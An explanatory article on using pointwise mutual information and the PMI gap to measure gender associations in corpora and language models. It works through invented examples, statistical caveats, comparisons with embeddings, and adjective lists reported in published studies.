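# Pointwise mutual information as a measure of gender bias in language models, and the difference between harmful and merely statistical associations

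## What PMI measures and why its results are ambiguous

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Linguists first used it on pairs of words. More recently, researchers have used it to measure which words are associated with women and which with men in a body of text or a language model. A word with a high PMI for women appears in descriptions of women more often than expected by chance. PMI is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a high score can reflect either a parti­cular stereotype, as with "hysterical", or a fact about sex differences, as with "pregnant".

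### How a language model comes to link words with gender

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Developers train it on a corpus, which is a large collection of text. At each step, they hide a word from the model or stop before the next word, then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the correct word gets a higher probability. Nobody enters a rule about women or men, but if sentences with "she" contain "pregnant" far more often than sentences with "he" do, training raises the probability of "pregnant" near "she" because that improves predictions. The same happens with "hysterical" if writers use it mostly about women.

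Names pick up associations in the same way. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) studies the words that models put beside politicians' names. In the final version, published under the same title, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier finding that models attach negative words to a first name if texts often mention someone with that name negatively, as with "Donald" and Donald Trump. The models in their study were trained on Wikipedia, books, news and general web pages, except for one trained only on tweets.

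Those models date from 2018 to 2020 and are much smaller than current ones. Developers now train chat models further on examples of good answers and on ratings, which can change the words the models produce. They still start by training the models to predict words in text that people wrote.

### The formula and where it came from

Researchers who measure gender associations usually count two sorts of word. Gendered terms are words or names that mark a person as female or male, such as "she", "brother" or "Mary". Trait words describe a person's character, looks, ability or role. For a gender *g* and a trait word *w*, the formula is

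$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,w)=\log_2\frac{p(g,w)}{p(g)\,p(w)}$$

Here *p(g,w)* is the probability that a description picked at random is of a person of gender *g* and also contains *w*, while *p(g)* and *p(w)* are the probabilities of each on its own. If gender and word were independent, the fraction would equal 1 and its logarithm, the PMI, would be 0. A positive PMI means that the two occur together more often than chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often.

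The ratio inside the logarithm is called the lift. With a base-2 logarithm, PMI is measured in bits and each doubling of the lift adds 1 bit, so a lift of 2 is 1 bit, a lift of 4 is 2 bits, and a lift of one half is −1 bit. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022) uses the natural logarithm instead, so each doubling adds 0.69. Readers may therefore need to convert scores from different papers before comparing them.

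The formula goes back to the information theorist Robert Fano, who published it in 1961. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) brought it to the study of words. Church and Hanks wanted a cheaper way to find out which words go together. Psychologists had done this by asking people, and in the best-known study a few thousand subjects wrote down a word in response to each of 200 words. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words in millions of words of Associated Press newswire. "Set" and "off" scored about 6 bits, which means the pair occurred more than 64 times as often as chance would predict. They left out pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because the score is unstable when counts are small.

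Church and Hanks called their measure the "association ratio", partly because it took word order into account and Fano's did not. Mohammad and Hirst, in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness*, call Fano's formula pointwise mutual information, the name that is now standard. The idea behind applying it to language comes from the linguist J. R. Firth, whom Church and Hanks quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

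Gender has been part of this research from the start. In the 1988 newswire, "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times, and "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. Church and Hanks wrote that such pairs illustrate biases "ranging from sexism to syntax", but did not discuss them further. More important here is their warning that the score "takes only distributional evidence into account", meaning that it depends only on where words occur. For example, it ranks "set for" above "set down", though "set down" would interest a dictionary-maker more because its meaning does not follow from its parts.

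### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model writes 50,000 short descriptions of people, 10,000 of women and 40,000 of men, and the word "pregnant" appears in 100 of the descriptions.

| | Women | Men | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Descriptions with "pregnant" | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Number expected by chance | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Lift | 4.5 | 0.125 | |
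| PMI | +2.17 bits | −3 bits | |

Women account for a fifth of the descriptions, so if the word were distributed at random, 20 of its 100 appearances would be in descriptions of women. The actual number is 90, which is 4.5 times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 4.5, or 2.17 bits. In the formula, *p(g,w)* is 90/50,000 = 0.0018 and *p(g)p(w)* is 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004, which gives the same ratio of 4.5. For men, the word appears 10 times instead of the expected 80, a ratio of one eighth, so the PMI is −3 bits.

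A word has a PMI of zero with both genders when its counts match the overall ratio of women's to men's descriptions, even if those counts are unequal. Suppose there are four times as many descriptions of men as of women. If "pregnant" appeared in 50 descriptions of each, its PMI would be +1.32 bits with women and −0.68 with men. Both scores would be zero if it appeared in 20 descriptions of women and 80 of men. Real data are often this lopsided. The politicians in the study by Stańczak and colleagues, for example, include roughly four men for every woman.

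PMI is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish how often descriptions containing a word are of women from how often descriptions of women contain the word. In the table, 90% of the descriptions with "pregnant" are of women, compared with 20% of all descriptions, and 0.9% of the descriptions of women contain "pregnant", compared with 0.2% of all descriptions. Both ratios are 4.5, which gives a PMI of +2.17 bits. This score doesn't show that the model presents women as pregnant, because a model that almost never describes a woman as pregnant can still get it. The same misreading is easy to make with less innocuous words.

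Some of the ten men's descriptions may mention a pregnant wife. Whether they enter the count, and so affect the PMI, depends on the counting rule. *Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, counted a gendered term and an occupation whenever both appeared in the same sentence. The paper notes that this rule links "doctor" with a male term in "he went to the doctor", although the sentence leaves the doctor's gender open. A rule that accepts only adjectives grammatically attached to the person described would not count "pregnant" when it refers to a man's wife.

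### One score, different reasons

If "hysterical" replaced "pregnant" in the table and every number stayed the same, the PMI would still be +2.17 bits with women and −3 bits with men. Most readers will feel that the two results call for different reactions, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why.

When Stańczak and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021, they expected a high PMI between "female" and "pregnant", but said that in an ideal, unbiased world, words such as "successful" or "intelligent" would score approximately zero with every gender. Stańczak makes the same point in her doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2023), where she expects a high score between "female" and "wife" but says the score for "loving" should be close to zero.

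Both contrasts are plausible, but they depend on the researchers' own knowledge and judgement, because the formula contains no expectation about "pregnant" or ideal for "intelligent". In their results for English, the adjectives that leaned towards women included "pregnant", "hysterical" and "fragile", and the scores alone gave no basis for separating the first from the other two. The neutral word for such a measured difference is "skew", which implies no view on whether the association is true or harmful, or whether it should be called "bias". Authors disagree about when that label applies.

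The two contrasts also leave out many cases. "Wife" is associated with women because of what the word means, and "pregnant" because of how human bodies work. Neither reason applies to "nurse", but its association with women is also different from that of "hysterical". Asking what would have to change in the world for a word's skew to disappear helps distinguish at least four sources of association.

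Some words are associated with a gender because of what they mean. A sister, for example, is female by definition. Linguists call this lexical gender, and Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, give "father" and "waitress" as examples. The link between "sister" and female would change only if English did. However, a man's biography can mention his sister, so the word's count for men need not be zero.

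**Biology.** The definition of "pregnant", by contrast, does not mention women, so the word's association with them is not a matter of logic. The association is still very strong because, for biological reasons, nearly everyone who is pregnant is a woman. There are exceptions because pregnancy depends on sex, while gendered terms mark social gender. Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish sex, which covers physical characteristics such as chromosomes and genitalia, from gender, which is a social category. A text may, for example, refer to a pregnant trans man as "he".

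**Present social fact.** Women make up 85% of the world's nurses, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025). The WHO's *State of the world's nursing report 2025* (2025) calls nursing a "highly feminized profession". Neither the definition of a nurse nor anatomy requires nurses to be women. The other 15% come to about 4.5 million of the 29.8 million nurses in 2023, and the proportion could change with pay, training and custom.

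Text may not match the proportion, either. Stańczak and Augenstein describe reporting bias, which means that how often people write about a kind of situation can differ from how often it happens. Writers sometimes say "male nurse" because they find it unusual, and each use raises the PMI of "nurse" with male terms. "To nurse" can also mean to breastfeed, so a program that does not distinguish word senses will mix a biological association into an occupational one.

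**Reputation.** The link between "hysterical" and women rests on what people have believed and said about women. According to *Meta‐Analysis of Comorbidities Among Hysteriform Disorders*, Egyptians nearly 4,000 years ago attributed women's unexplained symptoms to movements of the uterus, and Hippocrates kept that explanation when he coined the term "hysteria". In the 17th century the physician Thomas Sydenham placed the cause in the nervous system instead. The label was also used outside medicine, and *Se-duction is not sex-duction* describes it as a tool for treating women as intellectually and morally inferior and for justifying their confinement. The adjective is still in use, although hysteria disappeared from the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in 1980 (*Mind the Gap*, a study of Australian health research).

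Text records some changes in reputation. Garg et al. (*PNAS*, 2018) used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in) for each decade of American English. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. They warn against relying on the rank of any one word. Their caution is justified, because "hysterical" was still closer to women than "emotional" was in embeddings from Google News.

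The line between reputation and social fact is not firm. When physicians used hysteria as a catch-all diagnosis for women, hospital records would have shown that most hysterics were women, and a statistician of the time could have grouped the word with "nurse", or even with "pregnant". The records would have been accurate about who got the diagnosis, but they would also have been a product of the belief that hysteria was a women's condition.

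### "Factual" associations and representational harm

People who want to separate out the harmless associations often call them "factual", but the word can refer to any of the first three sources. "Sister" is associated with women by definition, "pregnant" by biology, and "nurse" by the current makeup of the workforce. Studies of debiasing, which tries to remove gender stereotypes from a model, tend to use "factual gender" only for associations by definition. Other people may use "factual" for workforce statistics such as the 85% figure. Two people can therefore agree that a model should keep its factual associations and still disagree about "nurse".

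Representational harm, the stated concern of the 2021 study of politicians, is harm done by how a group is portrayed. Stańczak and Augenstein, who surveyed 304 papers, take the idea from a 2017 framework by Kate Crawford and list five forms. Stereotyping repeats a widely shared, often negative generalisation about a group, which may or may not match the statistics. Under-representation gives a group too little presence. Denigration uses derogatory terms. Recognition failures happen when a system handles a group inaccurately. Ex-nomination treats one group as the norm that needs no label, as when people write "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman.

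A portrayal can do harm without using negative words. The same survey discusses benevolent sexism, meaning sexist attitudes that sound positive. It gives the example of "attractive", whose strong association with women can work against them if it weakens their association with "professional". Sorting high-PMI words into positive and negative ones would miss this kind of harm.

Crawford's framework distinguishes representational harm from allocational harm, the unjust distribution of opportunities or resources. If a model describes a woman in office as "hysterical", any harm lies in the portrayal, whereas a system that rejects her job application also deprives her of an opportunity. PMI is computed from descriptions, so it provides direct evidence about how a model portrays people but at most indirect evidence about hiring decisions.

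## How the PMI gap behaves as a measure

To put words on a single scale, researchers subtract each word's PMI with men from its PMI with women. The result, called the PMI gap, is positive for words that are more common in descriptions of women, negative for words that are more common in descriptions of men, and zero for words that are equally common in both.

### Why the word's overall frequency cancels

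For a word *w*, with *f* for female and *m* for male, the definition is

$$\mathrm{gap}(w)=\log_2\frac{p(f,w)}{p(f)\,p(w)}-\log_2\frac{p(m,w)}{p(m)\,p(w)}$$

The probability that a random description is of a woman and contains *w* equals *p(f)*, the probability that it is of a woman, times *p(w|f)*, the probability that a woman's description contains *w*. Writing *p(f,w)* as this product lets *p(f)* cancel in the first fraction, and the same step removes *p(m)* from the second:

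$$\mathrm{gap}(w)=\log_2\frac{p(w|f)}{p(w)}-\log_2\frac{p(w|m)}{p(w)}$$

Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing one fraction by the other. Both have *p(w)* underneath, so it drops out:

$$\mathrm{gap}(w)=\log_2 p(w|f)-\log_2 p(w|m)$$

The PMI gap compares the rates at which a word appears in two sets of descriptions. In the invented table, "pregnant" appears in 90 of 10,000 descriptions of women (0.9%) and in 10 of 40,000 descriptions of men (0.025%). The first rate is 36 times the second, so the gap is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. Subtracting the PMI for men (−3) from the PMI for women (2.17) gives the same result. A word ten times as common in both sets would have the same gap.

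The subtraction also solves a problem with unequal groups. Men make up 80% of the sample, so a word that appears only in descriptions of men has a lift of just 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 0.32 bits, while a word that appears only in descriptions of women has a lift of 1/0.2 = 5, or 2.32 bits. This difference comes from the size of the groups, but someone comparing the top of the two PMI lists might conclude that the model has a much more distinctive vocabulary for women. The gap compares rates within each group, so group size does not cap it.

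*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models in German, calls the PMI gap a co-occurrence bias score and computes it from the words in the models' outputs.

### Equal counts give equal scores

The PMI gap depends only on a word's counts in the two groups and the sizes of those groups, so "hysterical", with the same counts as "pregnant", also has a gap of 5.17 bits.

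This holds for any other measure computed only from those counts, such as a difference of percentages, an odds ratio or a significance test. A better formula can make the estimate more stable or the ranking more useful, but it can't separate the fact from the stereotype.

Some definitions of bias include morally neutral differences. *Estimación de sesgos en textos con Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* (Valentini, 2025), a master's thesis on the measure, defines textual bias as how much the language used for different groups or things differs. Valentini writes that some of these biases are morally neutral, such as the tendency of texts to present flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant.

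### How certain is a gap?

A PMI gap of 5.17 bits could be based on a hundred observations or on millions, and the figure alone has no margin of error. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* that the PMI gap is close to the logarithm of an odds ratio, so a margin of error can be calculated with a standard statistical tool.

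Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. Among the women's descriptions, 90 contain "pregnant" and 9,910 do not. Among the men's, 10 do and 39,990 do not. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{90/9{,}910}{10/39{,}990}\approx 36.3$$

which is close to the ratio of rates, 36. The approximation works because nearly all descriptions lack the word. It fails for very common words: if a word appeared in half of the women's descriptions and a quarter of the men's, the ratio of rates would be 2 but the odds ratio would be 3. In ordinary text hardly any trait word is that common, but a model that starts every biography with "dedicated" could produce one.

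The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the odds ratio is

$$\ln 36.3\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9{,}910}+\frac{1}{39{,}990}}$$

The square root is about 0.33, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 19 to 70, or 4.2 to 6.1 bits. The ten descriptions of men contribute nine tenths of the sum under the root, so collecting more descriptions of women would hardly narrow the interval.

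This calculation treats each count as an independent observation, so it understates the uncertainty when a model repeats the same sentence in dozens of descriptions, or when dozens of counts come from one long article about a nurse. Even a narrow interval doesn't show that a gap is objectionable. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of models trained on clinical notes, points out that a statistically significant difference in a related score need not mean that the model has an unintended bias, because many illnesses are more common in one sex.

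*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports a PMI gap of 1.3172 in natural logarithms, or 1.90 bits, for "nurse" in the 2014 English Wikipedia. Since e^1.3172 ≈ 3.73, "nurse" is about 3.73 times as likely to occur near a female term as near a male one.

The ratio of 3.73 for "nurse" adjusts for how common the gendered terms are, and male terms are much more common in Wikipedia. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) lists counts for each gendered term in the 2021 edition, which total 24.8 million for male terms and 8.4 million for female terms. If the 2014 edition had similar proportions, "nurse" would occur near female terms only about a quarter more often than near male terms. A word with a gap of zero would occur near male terms about three times as often as near female terms.

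### Zero counts and rare words

If no description of a man contained "pregnant", the formula would divide by zero and the gap would be infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Valentini and colleagues add 0.5. This changes little for "pregnant", since counts of 90.5 and 10.5 give a ratio of 34.5 instead of 36. But when a word has very few observations, the score depends mostly on the constant. For a word with counts of 3 and 0, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 28, while adding 0.1 gives 124.

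The gap is unreliable for rare words even when no count is zero. Suppose "plucky" appears in three descriptions of women and one of a man. Its ratio is 12 and its gap 3.58 bits, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 115, and with only four observations that interval is itself rough. One more man called plucky would halve the ratio. Suppose also that "kind" appears in 1,000 descriptions of women and 2,000 of men, which gives a ratio of 2 and a gap of 1 bit. A list sorted by gap would put "plucky" far above "kind", even though the estimate for "kind" is based on 3,000 observations.

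A large vocabulary has many rare words, so many such accidents appear at the top of the list. Among 1,000 words that each appear in four descriptions and have no connection with gender, about 27 will appear in at least three descriptions of women by chance, and each of those will have a gap of 3.58 bits or more.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, found this pattern in real data. They used Open Images, a collection of millions of photographs to which software has attached labels from a set of nearly 20,000. The mathematics is the same as for text, with images in place of descriptions and the labels "woman" and "man" in place of gendered terms. For each label they calculated the gap between "woman" and "man" under ten measures of association, then compared the 100 labels with the largest gaps. Here are three of the measures:

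| Measure | Images with the rarest label in its top 100 | Images with the most common label in its top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI | 15 | 10,551 |
| nPMI | 34 | 270,748 |
| Difference in percentages | 6,104 | 785,045 |

Rare labels filled the top 100 when ranked by PMI. "Dido Flip", a hairstyle that the software found in 140 images, and "Treggings", which it found in 126, were near the top of the list for women. As with "plucky", a rare label can have a huge ratio when only one image links it with the other gender.

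The difference in percentages, which fairness researchers call demographic parity, picked out common labels instead, such as "Happiness" and "Fashion", each attached to over 100,000 images. In the invented table, that measure would give "pregnant" less than one percentage point, despite the ratio of 36. A word in 50% of women's descriptions and 40% of men's would get ten points, though its PMI gap is 0.32 bits.

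Normalised PMI (nPMI) was the compromise that Aka and colleagues preferred. Its standard formula is

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(g,w)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(g,w)}{-\log_2 p(g,w)}$$

The score is 1 if gender and word never occur apart, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they almost never occur together. The formula needs its minus sign because the logarithm of a probability is negative. The paper's appendix omits it, so copying the formula from there would reverse the sign of every score.

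Rare pairs have a small *p(g,w)* and therefore a large divisor, which pulls their scores towards zero. The effect is visible if the counts for "pregnant" shrink or grow while the ratio stays at 36:

| Descriptions of women / men with the word | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 / 1 | 5.17 bits | 0.37 |
| 90 / 10 | 5.17 bits | 0.48 |
| 900 / 100 | 5.17 bits | 0.71 |

On Open Images, this put "Long Hair", which has 56,832 images, in the same top 15 as "Dido Flip". That mixture is useful for someone who wants a list of candidates to inspect by hand.

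However, the word's frequency no longer cancels in an nPMI gap, so the gap does not translate into a statement like "36 times as likely". It can even be non-zero when the word is equally common with both genders. Suppose that "smile" is four times as common as chance predicts both in photographs of women and in photographs of men, because photographs without people contain few smiles. Its PMI is 2 bits with each gender, so its PMI gap is zero. If there are four times as many photographs of men, with joint probabilities of 0.001 for women and 0.004 for men, the nPMI scores are 0.20 and 0.25, so "smile" leans towards men even though women and men smile equally often.

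An nPMI score also does not show whether it rests on enough data. A confidence interval around the PMI gap does, and a minimum count like that of Church and Hanks removes the scores with the least data. The German study requires only two occurrences of a word, so most of the noise remains. Another option is a regularised estimate, which pulls scores based on little data towards zero.

Three of the ten measures in the comparison (PMI, a variant with a squared term and a log-likelihood measure) shared all of their top 100 labels. In the forms that Aka and colleagues use, each of the three gaps increases with the ratio of *p(f,w)* to *p(m,w)*, so they must rank labels in the same order, and their agreement is no extra evidence for the ranking.

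### Counts compared with word embeddings

Researchers who look for stereotypes in text use word embeddings more often than PMI. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually 50 to 1,000 long, which acts as its position in space. Words that appear near similar words in the text end up close together. The embedding score for "nurse" is its average closeness to the female terms minus its average closeness to the male ones.

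Two words can be close in two ways, which *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2025) illustrates with boats. "Boat" and "dock" have a first-order association because they often appear together. "Boat" and "ship" may rarely appear together, but they have a second-order association because they share neighbours such as "dock". PMI measures only first-order associations, whereas embeddings mix both kinds.

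An embedding score is hard to trace to specific text. In a corpus of film and television subtitles, Valentini and colleagues found that "evil" was more associated with men by PMI but with women by an embedding measure. A researcher can trace the PMI result by reading the lines in which "evil" appears near "he" or "she". The embedding result may depend on thousands of other words, so no particular set of lines explains it.

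Embeddings do better than PMI when data are scarce. On Wikipedia, "nurture" had a statistically significant PMI gap but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not, and it was unclear from the counts whether "nourish" had no skew or just too few occurrences. Embeddings place synonyms close together, so evidence about a common word can also inform the estimate for a rare synonym. PMI users have to add the synonyms to their word lists themselves.

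For gender at least, simple counts of direct co-occurrence seem to capture most of the associations found in embeddings. Apsel and Jones took ten associations that an earlier study had found in embeddings, three of them about gender, and recomputed them on 67 million words of web text with a first-order measure, based on direct co-occurrence, and a second-order one. Nine were statistically significant on the first-order measure and five on the second-order measure. The link between women and family, as against men and career, was significant on both. The links between men and mathematics or science, as against women and the arts, were significant only on the first-order measure. The word lists were short, often eight words each, so a missing second-order effect may only reflect too little data.

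Word frequency also distorts embedding scores, as a 2022 study by Valentini and colleagues showed. They randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia five times. This kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so no word could have a real association with women or men. The embedding scores still associated frequent words with men, strongly so for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. With GloVe, one of the two embedding methods, they also associated rare words with women.

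The PMI gap showed no clear dependence on frequency in the same test, although it leaned slightly towards men at every frequency. The researchers suspect that both effects come from the greater number of male terms in the text. On the unshuffled Wikipedia, PMI gaps varied more from word to word among rarer words, as the "plucky" example would suggest. A single word's gap is therefore less reliable when the word is rare, even though the average gap does not clearly depend on frequency.

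Embedding scores can still be useful. Valentini and colleagues found that both methods had similar correlations with official figures on jobs and names. But the significance tests for the two methods measure different things. The usual test for embeddings shuffles the gendered terms between the female and male lists, so it shows how much a result depends on the choice of those terms. The interval for a PMI gap shows how much the gap depends on chance in the counts. In a test of androgynous first names, most had a significant PMI gap but only one had a significant embedding score, a difference due at least as much to the tests as to the names.

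### Reading PMI from a model's own probabilities

To measure a language model in this way, a researcher can have it write thousands of descriptions and count the words. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, took a shorter route with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words. They read the probabilities straight from the model:

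1. Give BERT the sentence "___ is a programmer" and record the probability that it fills the blank with "he".
2. Hide "programmer" as well, so that the sentence reads "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior, the probability of "he" when the model has no information about the job.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat the steps for "she" and subtract one result from the other.

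The final number is the log probability bias score. If the first probability is *p(g|w)*, the probability of a gender given the word, and the prior is *p(g)*, then step 3 computes

$$\log\frac{p(g|w)}{p(g)}=\log\frac{p(g,w)}{p(g)\,p(w)}=\mathrm{PMI}(g,w)$$

and step 4 gives the PMI gap. The invented table confirms it. Starting from the word gives the same lifts as before, 4.5 for women and one eighth for men, and dividing the first by the second gives 36 again.

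The prior is necessary because this calculation uses the probability of each gender given the word. Without the prior, the ratio would be 90 to 10, or 9, and would depend on how many women the sample contains. Counting gives the probability of the word within each gender, which already accounts for each group's size.

*BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), a study of word analogies, builds a similar score from a model's probabilities and calls it PMI. It notes that PMI is symmetric in theory, but that reversing the two items changes the score when the probabilities are estimated from a model. The log probability bias score is strictly a PMI only if the model's probabilities for different prompts are consistent with a single joint distribution, which BERT's training doesn't guarantee.

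The score was more sensitive than the embedding test that Kurita and colleagues compared it with. The embedding test, applied to BERT's internal vectors, found no significant association in any of five categories, including career and family, while the new score found significant associations in all five. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different target words. Many of the embedding test's words made the new method's sentences ungrammatical, so the researchers replaced them, mainly with common words such as "he" and "she".

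Other results from the same paper show how much the measure depends on the prior. About 88% of the job titles in a list of well-paid public employees leaned towards "he", as did 80% of positive adjectives and 79% of negative ones. Kurita and colleagues read this as a strong preference for male pronouns, but dividing by the prior was supposed to remove any general preference for "he". In a true PMI, the probability-weighted average of the lifts for "he", taken over everything that could fill the second blank, is exactly 1. If so many jobs and adjectives lean male, either other fillers lean female or the prior is a poor baseline for these words. The figures for positive and negative adjectives are nearly identical, so it is hard to attribute the result to what the adjectives mean.

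In a related finding, *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports that several earlier measures of bias in models like BERT are distorted because words for advantaged groups are significantly more frequent in text than words for disadvantaged ones. Using its own measures, the study still found bias in these models, but less than previous work had reported.

The log probability bias score is still used, for example in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness tests, and researchers have adapted the idea to models that predict the next word. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave such models a sentence like "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be a female word such as "she" or a male one such as "he". They then subtracted the same comparison for a neutral sentence, "Someone shopped at some store", which serves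 as the prior.

Across four models and 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, the score moved towards the stereotyped gender by an average of 0.81, which in natural logarithms multiplies the odds by about 2.2. When the person only "walked past" the cosmetics store, the average shift was still 0.66, so connecting the person with the store added little to the effect of mentioning it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model attributes the trait to the person.

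The neutral sentences were again an imperfect baseline, because concepts with no stereotyped gender, such as a coffee shop, also moved the models slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the "walked past" version. This error cancels in the overall average, which combines female and male concepts, but not in the score of any one concept. The method also worked only on base models, which have had no further training as assistants. Chat versions gave "she" and "he" almost no probability at that point in the text, so Chen and colleagues had to classify the chat models' written answers instead.

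### Word lists, windows and reference groups

These formulas all require a rule for what counts as a co-occurrence. Valentini and colleagues use eight female terms (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter) and the eight male equivalents, so "wife" and "husband" are not on the lists. The table shows how the sentence "The midwife told him that his wife was pregnant" would count for "pregnant" under different rules, where the window is the number of words allowed on either side.

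| Rule | Female co-occurrences | Male co-occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window of five words, original lists | 0 | 2 |
| Window of five words, "wife" and "husband" added | 1 | 2 |
| Window of two words, "wife" and "husband" added | 1 | 0 |

A sentence about a pregnant woman can raise the association of "pregnant" with men if it also mentions a man. Large corpora average out some of these accidental associations, but not systematic ones, such as those created by the frequent mentions of wives and daughters in men's biographies. A narrow window counts fewer unrelated words but also misses descriptions further from the person's name.

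A PMI gap that pools the words in each list also gives more weight to frequent terms. In the 2021 Wikipedia, "she" and "her" supply 86% of all occurrences of the eight female terms, so the pooled gap mostly reflects those two pronouns, and "hers", with 5,706 occurrences, barely affects it. The embedding score can measure a somewhat different thing with the same lists, because it averages over the terms and so counts "hers" as much as "she".

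The average PMI gap can stay stable when the set of gendered words changes. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analysis with five and then ten pairs of gendered words, and the estimate moved only from −0.194 to −0.208. Controlling for word frequency and length also made little difference. This suggests that an average over nearly 3,000 terms is fairly robust, but a single word's score is less reliable because errors in other words can't offset its own.

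A gap between women and men leaves out everyone else, and a word equally common for both can still be rare in descriptions of non-binary people. Aka and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the average of all the others, which can give a word a different score from a two-way comparison. The gap also doesn't show which group is responsible for it. In the career test by Apsel and Jones, men's names were equally associated with career and family words, so the whole effect came from women's names, which were closer to family words and further from career words than men's names were. Reporting both PMIs next to the gap would have shown this.

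Finally, researchers have to choose which value counts as unbiased. A PMI gap of zero means equal association and is the middle of the scale, but it is only one possible reference. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues that researchers should state their reference and lists alternatives, including the actual make-up of the workforce and the text on which a model was trained. The gap of 1.90 bits for "nurse" is a deviation towards women if the reference is equal association, but it could be too high, too low or about right if the reference is the workforce.

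## Words that texts and models attach to women and men

Studies that count words usually publish one list of words more associated with women and another of words more associated with men. Some of these associations clearly come from the word's meaning, from biology, from present social fact or from reputation. Others fit two of these sources, and quite a few look like accidents of the method.

### Adjectives in 3.5 million books

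In 2017, Rudinger, May and Van Durme used PMI to look for social bias in sentences that crowd workers had written for a dataset on inference. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) applied a more elaborate method to a much larger body of text, 11 billion words from 3.5 million digitised books.

A parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, had already linked the adjectives in these books to the nouns they describe. Hoyle and colleagues kept only the adjectives attached to 23 pairs of gendered terms, such as "king" and "queen" or "waiter" and "waitress", which left about 37 million noun-adjective pairs. Male nouns occur about twice as often as female ones in the books (62.7 million times versus 30.2 million).

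Their model adds three things to PMI: features of the noun other than its gender, a sentiment for each word and a safeguard against rare words. Its core is a formula for the probability of an adjective *w*, used with sentiment *s* (positive, negative or neutral), given a noun *n*:

$$p(w\mid s,n)\propto\exp\big(m_w+f_n\cdot\eta(w,s)\big)$$

The term *m_w* represents the adjective's overall frequency. The vector *f_n* records three features of the noun: its gender, whether it is singular or plural, and its basic form, which "king" and "queen" share. The deviation *η* measures how much each feature raises the adjective's probability. Because gender has its own deviation, the model can separate adjectives associated with queens in particular from those associated with royalty in general.

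Without sentiment, the safeguard and every feature but gender, the ranking is the same as a PMI ranking. In that case

$$p(w\mid g)=\frac{\exp\big(m_w+\eta_g(w)\big)}{Z_g}$$

where *Z_g* makes the probabilities for gender *g* add up to 1. If exp(*m_w*) is the word's overall probability *p(w)*, dividing by it and taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid g)}{p(w)}=\eta_g(w)-\log Z_g$$

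Since *Z_g* is the same for every word, sorting words by their deviation puts them in the same order as sorting them by PMI.

As a safeguard, the model penalises each deviation in proportion to its size. A large deviation for a word that occurs four times hardly improves the model's fit to 37 million pairs, so the penalty pushes it towards zero. A word that occurs thousands of times keeps most of its deviation. A second penalty keeps each word's sentiment close to its rating in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words marked as positive, negative or neutral.

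These are some of the adjectives that the model ranked highly:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | beautiful, lovely, chaste, fertile, vivacious | just, righteous, rational, brave, reliable |
| Negative | battered, barren, shrewish, unmarried, nagging | unreliable, lawless, brutish, idle, bigoted |

"Hysterical" is on a longer list of negative adjectives for women. Like "shrewish" and "nagging", it conveys little beyond a stereotype. "Rational" and "brave" similarly convey little beyond a stereotype of men, but a flattering one.

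"Barren" is harder to classify. Infertility is a medical condition that also affects men, but English speakers seldom call a man barren. "Battered" is negative and associated more with women, but it may be accurate in a book about domestic violence. The same goes for the verb "rape", whose object in these books is almost always female. Hoyle and colleagues comment that this fits what we know of the world, so an association can be ugly without being a stereotype.

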